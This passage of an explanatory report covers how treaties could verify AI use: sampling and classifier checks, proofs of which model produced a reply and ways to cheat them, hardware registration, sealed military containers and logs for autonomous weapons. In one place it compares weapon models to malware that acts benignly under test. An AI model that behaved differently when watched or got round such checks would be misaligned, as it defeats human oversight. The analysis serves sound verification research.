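By contrast, if a single user gets instructions for growing a dangerous virus once, the chance that 3,000 checks include that exchange is only about 1 in 83,000. The chance of detecting a single exchange equals the share of exchanges that the Verifier checks, so a 95% chance would require checking 95% of them. The next table gives the chance of finding at least one violation.

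| Share of exchanges checked | 1 forbidden exchange | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Repeating 1% of the exchanges would take about 290 chips, and repeating 10% would take about 2,900, so the checks in the bottom row would need a substantial data center of their own. Random checks work well against a company that routinely uses the wrong model or ignores its limits, but they are poor at catching rare misuse.

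### Filters that examine every exchange

Enforcing rules on forbidden subjects requires a cheap test that can examine every exchange. Many AI companies already check for prohibited content by running a small classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, alongside the main model. Scher and Thiergart propose an international version in which each country writes a classifier that the other has to run. The classifier would report only whether an exchange was permitted, and a committee from several countries could examine flagged exchanges on computers with no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this could add less than 10% to the cost of inference and take one or two years to develop.

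They also argue that a classifier could miss many violations and still be useful, because a serious project would probably need many exchanges. If a classifier catches one forbidden exchange in ten, and each detection is independent of the others, it has a more than 99.9% chance of flagging at least one exchange in a project that needs 100. But a user who finds a phrasing that gets past the classifier will use it again, so the real figure could be much lower.

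False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose again that 250,000 of the day's 250 million exchanges are forbidden, and that the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag about 225,000 forbidden exchanges and 2.5 million innocent ones, far too many for a committee to read. If it flagged only one in 100,000 innocent exchanges, the committee would have about 2,500 false alarms to dismiss each day, but the classifier would probably miss more of the forbidden exchanges.

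How broadly the rule is worded also matters. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ban on all discussion of cybersecurity would be easier to enforce automatically than a ban on offensive operations. But it would also deprive network defenders of a tool they need. The narrower ban is harder to automate because, as in the hospital example, the text may not reveal what the user intends.

### FlashProve

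A mathematical proof could replace the repeated calculation when checking compliance with a rule that allows only approved models. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One use Anthropic suggests is supporting regulators who permit only approved models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

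The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model. For each reply, it can then produce a zero-knowledge proof that the model with that fingerprint would give that reply to the prompt. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Preparing the fingerprint took about 39 minutes. The system then processed about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Anthropic reports that generating the proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needed to process the same text. Ticong specifies in *Anthropic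 Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with reading a prompt. Writing a reply usually takes more chip time per token, so the overhead for a whole conversation might be lower.

If each proof takes that much computation, proving every reply would require a data center dozens of times larger than the one providing the service. A treaty would need proofs for only a sample of replies. If the company committed to all its transcripts and the Verifier then picked 3,000 a day, one H100 could generate the proofs in about eight hours. One fingerprint lasts for about 16 million requests, or more than 14 years at 3,000 a day.

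This calculation does not account for FlashProve's limits, some of them serious. It can handle only a combined 1,024 tokens of prompt and reply, about half the length of the exchanges in the example. It works only on mixture-of-experts models such as Maverick, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

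By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the one that follows the text in its window, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. If the company cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. A company could therefore cheat by submitting only the harmless opening of a forbidden answer, unless network records showed how long the full answer was.

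Another problem is that the proof applies to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely token. Commercial services use ordinary rounded decimals and usually add some randomness to the choice of token. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version of Maverick matched the whole-number version at every position. An honest company would therefore fail a strict check unless it served its customers the whole-number version.

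In *FlashProve-Next*, an independent proposal despite its name, Song (2026) considers this the fundamental flaw in such systems. Song's design leaves the normal service unchanged and proves random pieces of its calculations, allowing for the rounding errors that each piece can produce. Under the default settings, however, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, or skip nearly half of the computation in some parts of the work, and still pass. Lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth would make a proof about 6.6 times as expensive. Song chose the defaults to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, which usually changes nearly all of the computation, but a state with a political motive could cheat more selectively.

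Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped. It has worked on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens with models of about 32 billion weights, and a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. But it does not fully hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, which would take a week at 3,000 checks a day. The system also requires the service to run the model in whole numbers, and this version's most likely token matches the ordinary model's only 86% of the time.

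If the neutral data center holds a copy of the model, it can use a check that takes much less computation. *TOPLOC* stores a compact summary of the model's intermediate calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. For all 250 million exchanges, that would come to about 4 terabytes a day. A checker with the weights can recalculate the summary much faster than the model wrote the reply. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, but the tests did not involve a government trying to forge summaries.

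FlashProve's main advantage for a treaty is that the weights never have to leave the developer's building, but it is not yet close to practical use. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the machine-checked mathematics and the running code all describe the same system. Anthropic labels the release an unmaintained research artifact, and Mint's *What is FlashProve?* found no announced plans to deploy it. Developers have their own reason to continue the work, since *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that such proofs could also reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model in use.

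A proof of this kind does not show what else the chips did, so the Verifier would still need network records and an account of the chip time.

### Privacy and secrecy

FlashProve protects the developer's secrets but not the user's, because whoever checks a proof needs the prompt and the reply. The commitment scheme in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* would have the company reveal only the conversations the Verifier selected, and only inside a secure facility.

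Even so, checking 1% of the exchanges in the example would send 2.5 million conversations a day to a building that a foreign government helps to control. Some would be about illnesses, divorces or legal trouble. Automating the checks and deleting the conversations quickly would reduce the risk to privacy, but users would still have to trust two governments that do not trust each other. A government could also adapt the system for finding questions about weapons to look for its political opponents.

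A classifier creates a further conflict between the two states. Scher and Thiergart want each classifier to be unreadable to the country that runs it, so that cheats can't practise getting past it. But that country can't be sure what the classifier detects. It might flag mentions of a certain military base, and 250 million yes-or-no answers a day could carry about 31 megabytes of information. Reporting only a daily total of flagged exchanges would limit the leak but give the Verifier little information.

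Governments will worry most about their own use of AI, since an intelligence analyst's questions can reveal what a country knows and what it plans to do. Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces might one day prove that they follow a rule on inference without revealing anything else, including the location of their chips. They also suggest that the parties could agree to delay any check, so that the questions are less sensitive by the time someone examines them. A long delay would be acceptable for a rule on approved models, provided the penalties were serious enough to deter cheating, but such a late check would be of little use if someone had asked how to make a weapon.

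The treaty's purpose determines whether the extra precision justifies these drawbacks. To enforce a cap on capability, the Verifier mainly needs to know which models are running and that none are being trained. Link limits and fingerprints can help establish both without anyone routinely reading conversations, although repeating a sample of exchanges would still expose some conversations to machines. Enforcing a treaty against misuse requires examining the conversations themselves, and random checks would still miss most rare cases.

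As a compromise, each country could read only its own users' conversations. The parties would agree on a filter, companies would run it, and the Verifier would check that it was running, just as it checks the model's fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which the chips work only after receiving a signed statement that the filter has examined the input. Foreign inspectors would learn very little about users, and criminals would find it harder to get help from the large commercial services. This arrangement would do much less to restrain a government that wanted the forbidden help itself, because the officials who handled the flagged conversations would work for that government.

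## Inference outside monitored data centers

All of these checks depend on the model running in a building the inspectors know about. But anyone with the weights can also run the model on an office server, a gaming computer or a military truck. With no company between the user and the model, nobody filters the questions or keeps a transcript. Satellites have no large site to photograph, and the machine may also be used for games or payroll. Harack and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem, because their methods prove only what happens on hardware that the parties have agreed to monitor.

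### How far behind the open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April, for example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months.

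*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a similar result using a different index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

Models small enough to run on a gaming computer trail the best models by more. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, lagged the best models by an average of 6.3 to 12.4 months, depending on which of four measures was used. Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

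Newer scores fit that range. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B in February 2026, and it runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Dubach reports in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that it generates 60 to 100 tokens a second on a secondhand card costing about $2,000. In Alibaba's own tests, the model matches or beats Claude Sonnet 4.5, then five months old, on some benchmarks. On Epoch AI's index, however, the hosted version scores ahead of a closed model from twelve months earlier but slightly behind one from ten months earlier.

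Home computers could fall further behind closed models. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. That would put home computers nearly two years behind the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched. However, this is a guess by one founder who is enthusiastic about running models at home.

If the recent pattern holds, a government that first saw a dangerous ability in a closed model would have about four months before anyone could download a model with a similar ability, and perhaps a year before such a model ran on a gaming graphics card.

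### One copy and thousands of copies

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much hardware a large open model needs. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which it uses 104 billion for each token. The weights come in a compressed format of about four bits each. Epoch AI uses 0.54 bytes per weight as a typical figure for such formats, so the file takes up about

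2.8 trillion × 0.54 bytes ≈ 1.5 terabytes.

Six of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, could hold that much, but they also need room for conversations in progress. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a test on 16 of these chips. Each user received 118 tokens a second, or 370 with a technique in which a small model predicts the next few words and the large one checks them. At the higher speed, one user could get 32 million tokens a day. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the installation needs 32 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars use.

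A single installation can serve many people. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running another open model with 1.6 trillion weights, configures eight chips to handle up to 512 conversations at once. That limit is a software setting, not a measured speed, but it suggests that a server room could serve a company department or a criminal group.

A large commercial service is harder to hide than a single copy of a model. Northflank, which sells hosting for open models, reports that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for commercial use of Kimi K3. A thousand copies on 16 chips each would need 16,000 chips and about 32 megawatts, roughly three times the minimum size that satellites can reliably detect. A project of that scale would have to use registered data centers or risk discovery. Rules on data centers can therefore still limit uses that need thousands of copies, such as automating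 a large part of a country's research, even if they miss single copies.

Whether a single copy of a model can run on unregistered hardware depends on the registration limit. MIRI's draft would leave at most sixteen H100s unregistered, which together have 1.28 terabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights would not fit, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's would take up about 0.9 terabytes by the same arithmetic. The owner of those chips could probably run one of the strongest open models without appearing on any register.

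On a gaming card, the model has to share the memory with two other things. Epoch AI's calculation for a 24-gigabyte card, which has about 22.4 gigabytes in the slightly larger binary units that computers use, goes like this:

| Use of memory | Binary gigabytes |
| --- | --- |
| Weights of a model with 27 billion weights | 13.6 |
| Temporary data for a conversation of 8,000 tokens | 6.6 |
| Supporting software | 2.0 |
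| Total | 22.2 |

A 32-gigabyte card can hold about 40 billion weights on the same assumptions. But some models now write 20,000 tokens of reasoning before they answer. This raises the temporary data to about 15 gigabytes and cuts that card's limit to roughly 25 billion weights. Owners can fit bigger models by shortening conversations, compressing the weights further or moving part of the model to the computer's ordinary memory, though this usually reduces quality or speed.

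### Choosing which hardware to cover

Negotiators have to decide which of these machines the treaty should cover. Harack and colleagues distinguish three scopes, from the newest AI chips to consumer graphics cards.

| Scope | Devices | Main owners | What stays free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest AI chips | A few million in 2025 | Large technology companies | Older chips that can still run the largest open models |
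| All AI chips | About 20 million in 2026 | Also smaller cloud companies, universities and unknown buyers | Gaming computers and laptops |
| Consumer cards as well | Probably hundreds of millions | Also households, schools and offices | Phones and ordinary processors |

A treaty covering only the newest chips is the easiest to start with, because those chips are the most powerful, the fewest parties hold them, and confidential computing exists only on fairly recent chips. But which chips are newest keeps changing, and a treaty that dropped chips as they aged would release a large stock of them every few years. About 19 H100s, a chip from 2022 with 80 gigabytes of memory, could hold Kimi K3's weights. The treaty should therefore keep covering any chip it has once covered.

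The main difficulty in adding older AI chips is finding their owners. Of the 20 million chips in the table, Epoch AI had not traced about 4.5 million to any company. Small operators are also more likely to resell their chips without telling anyone.

Adding consumer cards would greatly enlarge the regime and require inspectors to enter people's homes. Harack and colleagues call the number of chips "staggering" and do not estimate it, so the figure in the table is only a rough guess. If one inspector could check a thousand chips a year, as Shavit supposed for data centers, checking 100 million cards annually would take 100,000 inspectors. The inspections would still reveal little, because a card that ran a forbidden model the night before may be running a game when the inspector arrives.

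The benefit would also be small for most purposes. Harack and colleagues think consumer cards are unlikely to play a key role in making or running the largest models. People could in principle pool the cards, as they have to mine cryptocurrency, but Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large attempt. Neither point applies to a person running one small model, and Scher and Thiergart say that even laptops might need monitoring if small models became capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

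A treaty that restricts only training could exempt some AI chips. Scher and Thiergart consider chips that run models well but are too inefficient to train them. Some existing chips come close because they lack operations that training requires, but a state could probably approximate those operations or do them on other chips. A deliberately limited design would take at least two years to develop and test. Exempting such chips seems more suitable for small domestic owners than for a rival's army. The exemption would not work in a treaty that restricts inference, because inspectors would most need to monitor these chips.

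### Data centers in shipping containers

Military units have a stronger reason than households to refuse inspection, because an enemy who knows where their computers are can destroy them. Harack and colleagues propose a containerized data center, which is a sealed shipping container full of AI chips. The Verifier knows what is in the container but not where it is. They chose shipping containers because these are common, easy to move and don't need unusual infrastructure that might reveal their location.

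Engineers from both states would first examine the hardware together in a shared facility, because if they took turns, whichever side had it last could have altered it. They would then seal the hardware in a container with sensors inside that detect tampering. The chips, network switches and sensors would each have their own secret keys, so anyone trying to cheat would have to extract several keys without setting off an alarm.

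The military could then take the container anywhere. The container would keep sending evidence that its seal was intact and its chips were following the rules. These messages would travel through the military's own network, which would disguise where they came from. If contact broke for longer than an agreed number of seconds, the military might have to bring the container back for inspection.

The evidence could reveal the container's location. Harack and colleagues imagine a Verifier that sets off a small earthquake and notes when the container's sensors register it. If the shock travels 6 kilometres a second, a reading accurate to a tenth of a second gives the distance to within 600 metres, and a few earthquakes set off in different places would pinpoint the container. A sensor that reported only once a minute would leave an uncertainty of up to 360 kilometres. Shielding and less precise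 sensors would help hide the location, and the Prover could study the Verifier's software before allowing it to run. Harack and colleagues do not expect any of these defences to be perfect.

Repairs are also difficult because opening the container breaks the seal. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, a container with 128 chips would have about 22 failures a year. If each one permanently disabled a chip, the container would lose roughly a sixth of its capacity in that time. The owners could install spare chips and accept a gradual decline, or return the container to the shared facility for repair and inspection, which would take time and might reveal its movements.

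Armed forces might also refuse to commit to a record of every calculation, even if the container hid its position well. Harack and colleagues suggest that totals or other less specific data could still reassure a rival. The duty to stay in contact seems just as hard to accept, because in a crisis commanders would want their most important equipment to stop transmitting. The other side would then have to decide whether the silence was a precaution or the start of a violation. A quarter of a megawatt of power and waste heat would also be hard to hide.

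### Keeping development at known sites

The containers make most sense under the bargain described earlier, in which both governments keep development at known sites because they believe that development, rather than inference, shifts power between them. Each can then monitor the other's development closely and mostly leave the containers alone.

Harack and colleagues draw on a theory of why states go to war, in which rivals do better to bargain over the sources of future power than to wait until power has shifted. Governments have also tended to be more willing to regulate what they build in peacetime than how they use their weapons.

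The bargain simplifies verification, because the Verifier would only have to confirm that a container was not being used for development. Even that would be difficult, because 128 chips running at the speed assumed for training runs reach 10²³ FLOP, MIRI's cap on later training, in about three weeks. Reinforcement learning could also be done inside a container. The Verifier would need good evidence from inside each container, at least that the weights had not changed, and probably a limit on the number of containers.

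The underlying belief may not last either, because a state with hundreds of containers could use them to run models that do AI research, and so gain the kind of advantage the bargain was meant to prevent. The arrangement looks most useful for models that can help armies with translation, planning or analysis but are not yet good at AI research.

### When control at earlier stages is enough

Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the main hope is to keep dangerous models off unmonitored ones through the training rules and guarded buildings described earlier. Scher and Thiergart suggest that monitoring inference may be possible only if the weights are protected, but they warn that security against the most capable states could take many years to build.

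There is good evidence that this would slow the spread of new abilities. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares the best open models that the same laptop, with 128 gigabytes of memory, could run in May 2024 and May 2026. The best score on a common index rose by a factor of 4.7. Because the laptop was unchanged, nearly all of the improvement came from new models, and a treaty could have prevented their training and publication.

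Better home hardware would make much less difference. Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of 47 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. The memory of the top gaming card grew by a third, from 24 to 32 gigabytes, in a little over two years. At that rate of growth, one card could hold Kimi K3 in about thirty years.

The control has to cover small training runs as well as large ones. Training a model with 30 billion weights, small enough to run on a gaming card, on a trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban on initial training but above the level at which developers would need permission. A developer could do this secretly on sixteen unregistered H100s in about eleven months, and could train the model on text from a more capable one. A treaty with California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover such a run.

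Controls at earlier stages cannot contain weights that are already public, because nobody can recall the copies. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so a treaty that banned new releases tomorrow would still leave the world with roughly the abilities that closed models had four months ago. That level would rise with each month of negotiation.

Harack and colleagues mention that web browsers could check a certificate for every AI tool they connect to, much as they now check that a website's connection is secure. This would require changes across the whole internet, which they consider probably infeasible in the short run. The check would help people avoid unapproved services, but it would not stop someone from running a model on their own machine.

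A cap on AI capability can work even with copies of Kimi K3 in circulation, if the danger begins with much stronger models. Those copies are a bigger problem for a treaty against misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon needs only one.

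## Rules on weapons and other devices that carry AI

A military drone with an AI model on board is an unmonitored computer. It is at least as hard to check as a gaming computer, and the army that owns it has much stronger reasons to refuse. Harack and colleagues call rules on such devices the most explored part of AI verification, because researchers have debated limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They still expect these rules to remain politically very difficult to verify, even if the technology improves.

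### From trained model to armed drone

Harack and colleagues divide the life of an AI-enabled device into three stages: developers train and test a model, a factory or workshop installs it in the device, and soldiers switch the device on and use it. A different organisation may handle each stage, and inspectors may be able to check a rule at one stage but not at another.

A loitering munition is a small drone with an explosive charge that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. In a hypothetical example, when an onboard model detects what looks like a tank in the camera's pictures, the munition radios the picture to an operator, who approves or refuses the attack. If a treaty required this approval for every target, the owner could try to prove that the model cannot set off the charge, that the processor is too weak for the munition to work without a human, that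 the installed model is one inspectors have approved, or that soldiers followed the rule in real attacks.

### Keeping the model away from the warhead

Engineers could keep the warhead unarmed until it receives a coded signal from the operator, and run no wire from the model's processor to the arming circuit. To prove this, the owner would show the circuit diagrams to an inspector, perhaps from a neutral country, then open a munition and demonstrate that nothing the processor does can arm the charge. The inspector would have to repeat the demonstration in some form for all munitions of that type. Harack and colleagues consider this technically possible today.

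But it would reveal a great deal. The inspector has to understand the radio receiver to confirm that only the operator's signal arms the warhead, and a rival with the same knowledge could build a better jammer. Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could in theory use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to devise countermeasures. Researchers have proposed ways to compare nuclear warheads without revealing their design. Similar methods might one day work for circuit boards, but they are still speculative for AI weapons.

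A technician could undo the separation by adding a wire. Another inspection, an informant or a captured munition might expose the change. The owner could also leave the munition unchanged and replace the operator with a program at the command post that sends the arming signal automatically. The munition would still pass every inspection, even though no human had approved arming it.

The rule would still restrict the weapon, because the munition would have to stay in contact with the command post, and an enemy can jam radio links. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing an optical fibre. But the model may still be steering after a human arms the warhead, and the separation in the wiring does not stop it from diving the munition into a different vehicle.

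### Hardware too weak to act alone

The owner could instead show that the munition lacks the computing power, memory, internal data speed or electricity for full autonomy. An inspector would examine the processor and battery and perhaps run a standard calculation to measure their limits.

Recognising a vehicle takes little computation, which makes it difficult to prevent by limiting a munition's computing power. If a model needs 10 billion operations per picture and the munition examines ten pictures a second, it needs 10¹¹ operations a second, one four-thousandth of what the data center chip in the earlier example can perform. A limit low enough to prevent this might also prevent the munition from navigating by camera, which its owner would want it to do when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

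Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons do not need AI. A munition that homes in on any radar transmitter can select a target with simple electronics. Weak hardware therefore prevents some kinds of autonomy, such as telling a tank from a bus, but not cruder ones.

A rival would learn how quickly the munition can process images, and could then work out how many decoys would overwhelm it. A workshop could get around the limit by fitting a faster board. More efficient software could get around it without changing the hardware, because a processor half as fast can do the task if it takes half as many operations.

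### A missile that inspectors could measure

Arms control inspectors have previously distinguished banned weapons from permitted ones that looked like them. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had an identical first stage, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned only the SS-20. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the radiation pattern outside the canister differed.

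This measurement had three properties that a check on software lacks. The banned feature was physical, since three warheads contain more nuclear material than one, in a different arrangement. The neutrons passed through the canister wall, so inspectors did not have to open the canister or learn how the warheads worked. And a state could not turn one missile into the other in a few minutes after the inspectors left.

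Two loitering munitions can have identical hardware even if one waits for approval before it strikes and the other does not. The difference is in the data stored on a memory chip, and it doesn't affect the weapon's weight, shape or temperature. Even an inspector who could read the whole model file would find it hard to predict what the model will do. Help Net Security compares the problem to malware that stays inactive when it detects a test environment and acts only when it reaches a real target.

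Running electronics emit radio waves that vary with the calculation, and Harack and colleagues mention a "very speculative" idea of using these emissions to identify the software in a device. The device would have to be switched on, and it is unclear whether the method would work against a state trying to deceive the inspector. Neutron counting worked between adversaries because faking the reading would have meant changing the missile, whereas faking radio emissions might only require adding a transmitter.

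### Showing which model is on board

If nobody can identify a model from outside, the weapon has to provide evidence of what it contains. The owner must first show, with tests like those for large models, that a model follows the rules, and then show that the munition contains that model. The main obstacle is that the owner can change a device after inspectors have approved it, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem.

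Suppose an army has 10,000 of these munitions, and a technician needs five minutes to load a new file onto each. Ten technicians working around the clock could convert the whole stock in three and a half days. If inspectors came once a month, the army could pass an inspection and have a fully autonomous force within a week.

Harack and colleagues describe three ways to tie an approved model to a device. None exists in a form that a treaty could use.

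| Mechanism | How it would work | Could the owner update the model? | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fingerprint | The device proves which model it has loaded | Yes, if inspectors record each new fingerprint | Secure hardware and a jointly verified place to load the models |
| Licence | The chip runs a model only with a licence for that chip and that model | Yes, with a new licence | Reliable licensing systems for chips |
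| Permanent pairing | The model runs only on that device, and the device runs only that model | No | The hardware, whose design is highly speculative |

In the version of the fingerprint that Harack and colleagues consider least speculative, engineers load the approved model in a facility that both states have checked. The munition's chip then encrypts the model with a secret key that exists only in that chip, perhaps derived from tiny manufacturing irregularities. Inspectors record a fingerprint of the encrypted file so they can later check that the file is unchanged without seeing the model.

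The encryption also protects the owner's model from an enemy who picks up a munition that failed to explode. The design would destroy the key if the chip was damaged or lost power. Ideally, inspectors could still check a munition after an attack by recovering the fingerprint from the wreckage. Harack and colleagues think several years of focused work might produce all this, but they call the estimate very rough and the feasibility very uncertain.

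Even a perfect fingerprint covers only the memory that inspectors know about, so they would have to rule out a second chip with another model on it. The fingerprint also has to include more than the model, because a few lines of ordinary code or a setting in the mission file may determine whether the munition waits for approval. Soldiers need to change mission files before every flight.

Updates would cause the most difficulty in a war, when the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and jamming. If the army updated all 10,000 munitions monthly and each installation took ten minutes in the shared facility, three workstations running day and night would be enough. But the army would have to bring every munition back from the front once a month and submit every new version for approval to a body in which its rival had a say. The rival could delay an urgent update by asking for more tests. An army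 would probably accept this only for a small number of especially dangerous weapons that it rarely updates.

### Sealed records of each attack

The remaining approach is to check what soldiers did with the weapon. A chip could enforce simple rules while the munition flies, much as civilian satellite navigation receivers must shut down above certain speeds and altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. For example, the chip might block the munition from diving without an approval code. Harack and colleagues see several problems. The checks use computing power that a small weapon may not have. Because they run on the owner's device, the owner can study them and learn to get around them. Few armies would also accept a weapon that might shut off in battle.

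Keeping records for later examination avoids these difficulties. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) are concerned that a state that breaks such an agreement may gain an advantage in war over one that keeps it. They propose records that would let a state show afterwards that a human controlled an attack. According to Harack and colleagues, the proposal needs no speculative technology, only minor changes to how armies handle their data.

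For the loitering munition, the control station might record the pictures the operator saw, the targets the model suggested, the operator's decision and the time of each. After the flight, the station would send the file's hash to the other state or to a treaty body as a commitment, and the army would keep the file until someone disputed an attack.

Sending one string per flight would tell a rival how many munitions the army was using. A method called a Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the strings together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single string covers all the flights. An army with a thousand flights in a week could send one string for the whole week. To disclose the record of one flight, it would supply that file and about ten intermediate strings, which reveal nothing about the other flights except roughly how many there were. Adding blank records would hide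 the number too.

File size depends on the device. One video stream at 5 million bits a second produces about 1.1 gigabytes in a half-hour flight, which is easy to store. An unmanned boat on a six-month patrol would produce nearly 10 terabytes from a single camera. Harack and colleagues think storing everything on board may be impractical for such long missions. An army could store the data centrally instead, but the Verifier would then have more reason to doubt that it came from the device.

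A commitment does not prove that the original file was true, and an army could commit to a staged recording or leave out a flight. Examiners would need other evidence to compare with the army's records. The side that came under attack knows when and where the munition struck, and may have wreckage, its own video and radio intercepts. If it names a strike for which the army has no record, the missing record is evidence too.

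The record is least complete when the radio link fails. The control station's file may then end several minutes before the strike, and the munition's own data is destroyed when it explodes. Jamming also gives an army its strongest reason to let the munition choose a target alone. A treaty would therefore need a rule for lost contact. It could require the munition to land, or allow it to attack only a target that the operator approved before the link failed. The second rule would be hard to check, because no one would have a record of the last few minutes.

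Even a complete record may not show whether the operator exercised any judgment. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) describes a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. The log would show a human approval for every attack. Times and pictures would help, since an operator who approved forty targets in two minutes could hardly have studied them. But a treaty would have to specify how much information and time an operator needs, and states have not agreed on that.

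Harack and colleagues would prefer to have software in a neutral facility examine the records and give the verdict, so that no foreigner sees the pictures. They expect this to be extremely challenging, because legal rules on matters such as proportionate harm are hard to turn into a calculation. If people examined the records instead, they would inevitably learn about the army's tactics, staff and equipment. Delaying the examination would make this less harmful, as it would for data center records, but here the delay might have to last several years.

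Gubrud and Altmann summarize their proposal in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adding national intelligence and routine inspections of the places where armies develop, make, store and use remotely operated weapons. They conclude that no member would then think the "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits" of cheating were worth the risk. That looked more plausible in 2013. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) cites growing reports that armies already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and an army that expects heavy jamming will not regard the benefits as hypothetical.

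The logs still seem the best of the four options for a rule on human approval, because they record the decision itself and leave the army free to update its software. Logging has to be in place before an attack, since nobody can reconstruct afterwards what an operator saw. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, counts around 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft and around 30 that produce them, so a scheme that covered only the largest powers would miss many users.

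### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

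The group adopted its report on September 4, 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the contents at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic and unofficial transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The agreed elements characterise the weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies to them, require control and human judgment, and list measures to reduce risks and assign responsibility. The text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

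According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the day of adoption that the characterisation depends on what a weapon "is capable of", whatever its purpose or main function. The loitering munition would be covered if it could choose and attack any tank in a valley without a human. The chair distinguished between a particular formation that officers have picked and a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. This legal distinction is sensible, but it makes a Verifier's job hard, because the capability may depend on software that no outsider can see.

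States weakened the text before adopting it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked them to keep the July draft's requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version drops all four terms, as well as references to design and development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The loss of traceability matters most for verification, since sealed logs are a way of making an attack traceable. Dropping references to design and development also shifts the text's focus toward use, which outsiders find hardest to check.

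The transcripts and Reuters give these positions:

| State | Position |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and sought flexibility on human judgment |
| Russia | Considers existing law sufficient and wants each state to decide how humans exercise control |
| China | Supports developing rules within the convention, through a mandate that all members accept |
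| United Kingdom | Wants further work within the convention that can command broad support |
| Austria | Wants negotiations on a binding protocol, and says another round of discussion will not resolve the differences |
| Türkiye | Opposes using the text as a basis for a binding instrument |

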